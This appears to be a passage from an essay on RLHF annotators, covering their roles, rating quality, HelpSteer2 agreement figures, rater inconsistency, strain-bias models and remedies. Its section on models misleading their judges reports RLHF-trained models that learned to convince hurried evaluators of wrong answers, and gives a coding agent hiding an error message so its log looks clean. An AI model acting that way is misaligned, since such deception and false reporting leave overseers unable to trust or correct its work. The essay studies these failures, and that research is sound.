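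Annotators' origins can matter even when a developer wants only its own preferences reflected, because instructions never cover everything. NVIDIA's guidelines for HelpSteer3 cover errors, repetition and awkward phrasing in great detail, but they don't specify how often a response should use the word "nuanced". On points like this, annotators have to rely on their own sense of good writing. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, ask whether paid annotators follow their instructions or their own values. Annotators probably do some of both, in proportions that depend on the task.

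Annotators can also provide evidence about something the designers don't know. A developer who wants to know whether a program works needs annotators who understand programming, and a large share of Egyptians and Indians among them is no cause for concern. But if the question is what a community finds offensive, the obvious approach is to ask a representative sample of that community, and people in Britain and Canada are poor substitutes for people in Nigeria. For judging harm, Coyne thinks a wide range of backgrounds may matter more than exact proportions, since people often notice dangers to themselves that outsiders miss.

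In the third role, authority, annotators decide what the chatbot should do because of whom they represent, somewhat like a small legislature. Coyne says this requires a random or representative group and a developer that agrees to accept its decisions. Nothing published about Remotasks or Outlier describes anything close to this arrangement. Scale chooses the workers and can overrule or remove them. Replacing some Americans with Kenyans would make the workforce more diverse without giving it any authority over the developer.

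The distinction also affects who is responsible for the result. A company might present its chatbot as reflecting human preferences while controlling the guidelines and removing annotators who disagree with it. Coyne warns that the company could then appear to share responsibility with people who had little say. He recommends that developers split annotation into separate questions and choose people to suit each one. For instance, a developer could hire engineers anywhere to judge code and a representative panel to judge political answers. This is more sensible than asking a single workforce which answer is "better" and deciding afterwards what the choice meant.

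Outsiders can rarely check which of these a developer has done. Lambert and colleagues complained in 2023 that companies seldom released their reward models and did not always document how they collected and adjusted the labels. Anyone can probe a public chatbot for flaws, but not a private reward model, which its owner may reuse to train the next chatbot. Ryan and colleagues noted in 2024 that InstructGPT's researchers had reported their annotators' demographics, but that most later creators of human-written preference datasets had not. NVIDIA's country table is an improvement, but it gives only each country's share of the annotators in each part of the dataset. To learn whether Nigerian and British annotators prefer different prose, researchers would need both groups to judge the same answers under the same instructions.

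## What experiments and formal models show about rater quality and working conditions

Before the 2023 reporting on Remotasks, alignment researchers were already arguing about how carefully annotators work. In a 2022 thread on the forum LessWrong, *Don't you think RLHF solves outer alignment*, a user asked whether RLHF solves the problem of giving an AI system an objective that matches what people want. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, replied that RLHF leaves the objective almost entirely undefined. In practice, he wrote, it meant hiring "some mechanical turkers" (people who do small jobs on Amazon's Mechanical Turk) and having them think "for like a few seconds".

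Jacob Hilton, who led the WebGPT project and co-wrote its paper with Nakano and colleagues, called this description mostly wrong. He said most of the challenge of RLHF was getting people to reward the right thing at sufficient scale. His annotators had a 17-page manual and spent an average of ten minutes on each comparison. He estimated that the difference between a few seconds of crowdwork and what his team did accounted for about a third of the effort on WebGPT, or two thirds if he included the citations the model supplied to help annotators check its answers.

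Habryka conceded that he should have said minutes and that a hundredfold difference was important. But he kept to his main point, that people with perhaps half an hour of training were thinking about each item for a few minutes. He saw little difference between Mechanical Turk workers and those from Upwork or Scale AI, and quoted a passage about hiring through Upwork and Scale that he took to be from Hilton's paper. The passage is about InstructGPT, and Scale supplied none of WebGPT's annotators. Hilton's ten-minute figure therefore shows how carefully a developer can work with a few dozen people, but it is not evidence about the pace on Scale's platforms.

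Higher pay might not eliminate rater error either. *Compendium of problems with RLHF*, a forum post from soon after this exchange, lists systematic human error as a problem even when a developer pays $50 an hour, as OpenAI had done for some work. Neither side had an experiment in which the same people judged the same answers under better and worse conditions. Such experiments are scarce, partly because real annotators are expensive. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, point out that researchers often use simulated feedback instead. Simulated feedback includes errors from fatigue or misread instructions only if researchers program them in.

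### How one customer raised agreement

NVIDIA's account of HelpSteer2 is the best public record of the quality of labels from Scale's annotators. Wang and colleagues kept the 0-to-4 ratings of the first HelpSteer but had at least three people rate each answer. They measured inter-annotator agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones:

κ = 1 − (average squared difference between annotators) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

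In the initial collection, kappa for helpfulness was 0.465, meaning the squared differences between annotators' ratings were more than half as large as chance would produce. Kappa for coherence was only 0.169, but this probably overstates the disagreement, because nearly all the answers were coherent and there was little real variation to rate.

NVIDIA and Scale then clarified the guidelines. Annotators had not known, for example, whether to consider earlier turns of a conversation when rating coherence, or how to rate helpfulness when the request was unclear. Scale also removed the work of annotators it considered "untrusted" or who consistently disagreed with others. After these changes, kappa for helpfulness reached 0.706. NVIDIA next dropped the samples on which annotators still differed by more than two points, about 10% of the total, and kappa rose to 0.791. In all, the two companies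 discarded about half of the annotations.

Some of this improvement comes from selection. If the first three annotators differed by more than two points on helpfulness, Scale brought in two more, and the dataset kept only the three ratings that agreed best. Suppose the first three people rate a political answer 4, 4 and 1, and the next two rate it 4 and 1. All five ratings average 2.8, but the dataset keeps only the three 4s, which agree perfectly and average 4. The two low ratings might come from people who skimmed the answer or from people who noticed a slant that the others shared, and the procedure drops them in either case. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement can reflect individual preferences, and chose the two-point cutoff as a compromise between keeping data and reducing noise.

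The filtered data produced a much better reward model. NVIDIA trained the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model separately on the original HelpSteer and on HelpSteer2, then tested each version on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. The model scored 66.1% with HelpSteer and 88.8% with HelpSteer2, although HelpSteer2 has fewer rated answers. More careful rating can't explain the whole difference, since HelpSteer2 also used different prompts and answers from stronger models.

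This record complicates the criticism of the platforms. Scale's annotators disagreed a lot at first, partly because of problems with the instructions, but a customer willing to pay for several ratings per answer and discard half of them could get useful data. Such checks could well have caught some of the rushed work that van Bergeijk described, but they are much less useful when most annotators make the same mistake.

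### Disagreeing with oneself

Annotators can also contradict their own earlier ratings. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) examines this in two existing datasets. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot answers, and in PluriHarms 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, from 0 to 100. The paper compares the scores that the same person gave to identical or similar items, and counts a difference of 15 points or more as inconsistent. About 20% of the pairs in PRISM and about 36% in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

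One annotator scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. The 36% figure for PluriHarms probably overstates the problem, because some of the prompts were similar rather than equivalent, and a careful person might rate them differently. For three pairs that the researchers judged equivalent in meaning, about 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30.

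Ghafouri and colleagues think carelessness only partly explains the inconsistencies, which persisted among annotators who passed attention checks. They borrow the idea of a "non-attitude" from survey research: a person who has no opinion on a question may still answer it because the form requires an answer. Few people have a stable view on how good "Hi there!" is as a reply. Someone may also weigh several considerations differently each time. One annotator gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps finding it balanced on one day and evasive on another. Higher pay would not obviously make that annotator more consistent.

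In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. A developer who filters out inconsistent annotators may therefore train a stricter chatbot without deciding to.

The result doesn't establish that the consistent annotators were right. Someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so selecting for consistency may partly select for severity. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. They also didn't vary pay or time limits or test Scale's annotators, so their results are about human judgment in general.

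### What averaging leaves behind

Developers often hope that mistakes will cancel out over many labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, set out a simple model of when they won't. They draw on press reports and research about distressing material, heavy workloads and low pay in data work, and suppose that strain changes which answers people prefer. If *p*₀ is the usual probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B, *f* is the fraction of labels that people give under strain, and δ is how much strain changes the probability, then the share of labels for A is

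*p*₀ + *f*δ

Suppose that annotators would normally split evenly between A and B. A fifth of the labels come from people under strain, which makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose A. The share for A becomes 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.15, or 53%. Hiring ten times as many people under the same conditions would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the three-point shift.

Annotators who share a vendor, a region and a schedule may also resemble one another in their judgments. This has a different effect: it makes a large workforce less informative than its size suggests. For *N* annotators in equal clusters of *n*, with a correlation ρ between people in the same cluster, the number of independent annotators who would give equally precise results is

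*N* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With 1,000 annotators in clusters of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is 1,000/20.9, or about 48. If all 1,000 annotators judged one pair of answers and the true split was even, the standard error would be about 7.2 percentage points, compared with about 1.6 for 1,000 independent people. A three-point shift would then be hard to detect, although it would still affect the training. The shift would be the same size even if everyone's errors were independent.

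Training could enlarge this shift, just as it could enlarge the slight preference for wordy abstracts. In the ideal case with β at 0.05, the odds of the favoured answer would rise by a factor of about 11.

These inputs are illustrative, since Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk did not measure any of them among RLHF annotators, and the result depends heavily on them. If strain changed preferences by 1 point instead of 15, the labels would shift by 0.2 points. Most of the evidence that data workers suffer sustained strain also comes from content moderation, where people look at violent or abusive material all day. Comparing restaurant recommendations in Dutch doesn't expose annotators to such material, though some preference tasks do involve abuse or self-harm.

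The paper also predicts that strained annotators will favour answers that offer immediate emotional reassurance and delay practical advice. The researchers say what would count against this, such as preferences that stay stable over time after accounting for topic, model version and guidelines. The most direct test needs records of what each annotator saw and chose over time, which developers and vendors rarely release. The researchers propose a pilot study on public models, but even a positive result could not show that strain was the cause.

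The arithmetic applies to any pressure that biases people in the same direction, including time pressure. Outlier's rule of half pay after 20 minutes gave everyone on a project the same reason to rush. If rushed people tended to choose the longer or more confident answer, they would agree with one another more, and a filter based on agreement would keep their labels. The reward model would also score well when tested on further labels from the same people. Scale or one of its customers could estimate δ by having the same annotators judge a few hundred pairs with and without the time limit.

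### When the model misleads its judges

RLHF can also make models' answers harder to judge. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) studied people who evaluated models' answers under a time limit. After RLHF, the models were better at convincing these people that an answer was right than at getting it right. The study did not involve Scale's workforce, but its result is relevant to any platform where annotators have a few minutes to check a difficult answer. Training reinforces whatever raters approve, so it can teach a model to make errors that hurried raters miss.

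More time would presumably help with some of these errors, but not with information that the annotator never sees. In AXRP's *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (2024), a podcast interview, Emmons describes a formal model in which a person sees only part of what an AI system does and estimates from that part how well things have gone. RLHF then trains the system to maximise the person's estimate. This can lead to what Emmons calls "deceptive inflation", defined partly by the person overestimating the outcome more than they would if the system followed the best policy by their actual preferences.

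For example, a coding agent might hide an error message so that the log looks clean. An annotator could read the log for an hour, at any rate of pay, and still approve the work. In the model, this problem arises without any fatigue or carelessness, which suggests that treating annotators better would not be enough to make RLHF sound.

### Remedies and their limits

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) make a similar distinction in their survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They class mistakes due to limited time, attention or care as tractable, meaning developers could reduce them while still using RLHF. They class people's inability to judge difficult tasks well, and models' ability to mislead them, as fundamental limitations. They also see an unavoidable trade-off between the cost of feedback and its quality. The complaints about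 Remotasks and Outlier mostly concern the tractable problems and who pays to solve them.

Hiring specialists is one remedy. The annotators for HelpSteer2 lacked programming expertise, so Wang and colleagues filtered out prompts that contained code. For its next dataset, NVIDIA had Scale recruit separate annotators for coding. Specialists can catch bugs that generalists would reward, but they still have an incentive to hurry, and their expertise is no longer enough when the model knows more than they do. In his talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike said that developers could still "just pay a bunch of humans" for many judgments, but that this would eventually stop working.

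Developers can also have another model judge responses, which is cheap and gave good results by mid-2024. In NVIDIA's comparison, an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained with data from GPT-4 scored 90.8% on RewardBench, slightly above the 70-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer2. NVIDIA still paid for human labels, partly because large AI companies' terms forbid customers from using model outputs to develop competing models.

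An AI judge trained on human preferences may pass on its annotators' habits to the chatbots it rates, including any bias caused by hurry or strain. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of Tulu 3, an open model trained partly on preference ratings by GPT-4o. If GPT-4o favours a certain emotional tone, Tulu could learn that tone without any person having judged its answers. Their proposed pilot would look for a shift in tone at successive stages of Tulu's training, though it could not trace the shift back to GPT-4o's annotators.

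The third remedy is to avoid relying on human preferences where possible. If a task has a checkable answer, a program can reward the model for passing a software test or reaching the correct number, so the reward doesn't depend on whether an annotator finds the answer convincing. In August 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called the reward model "just a vibe check" and contrasted it with real rewards such as winning a game (quoted in Willison, 2024). He thought nobody had yet convincingly used such rewards to train language models on open-ended tasks at scale. Checkable rewards have since become a much larger part of training, especially in mathematics and programming.

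Checkable rewards reduce but don't eliminate the need for preference labels. Tulu 3's last stage of training used checkable rewards and no new preference labels, but one of the networks that guided it started from a reward model trained on preferences. Many requests also have no correct answer to check. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* gives as examples which poem is better, which explanation is clearer and which tone is kinder. Ghafouri and colleagues say that preference data remains central to safety training and personalization, where judgments about values matter most and where they expect people's answers to be least stable.
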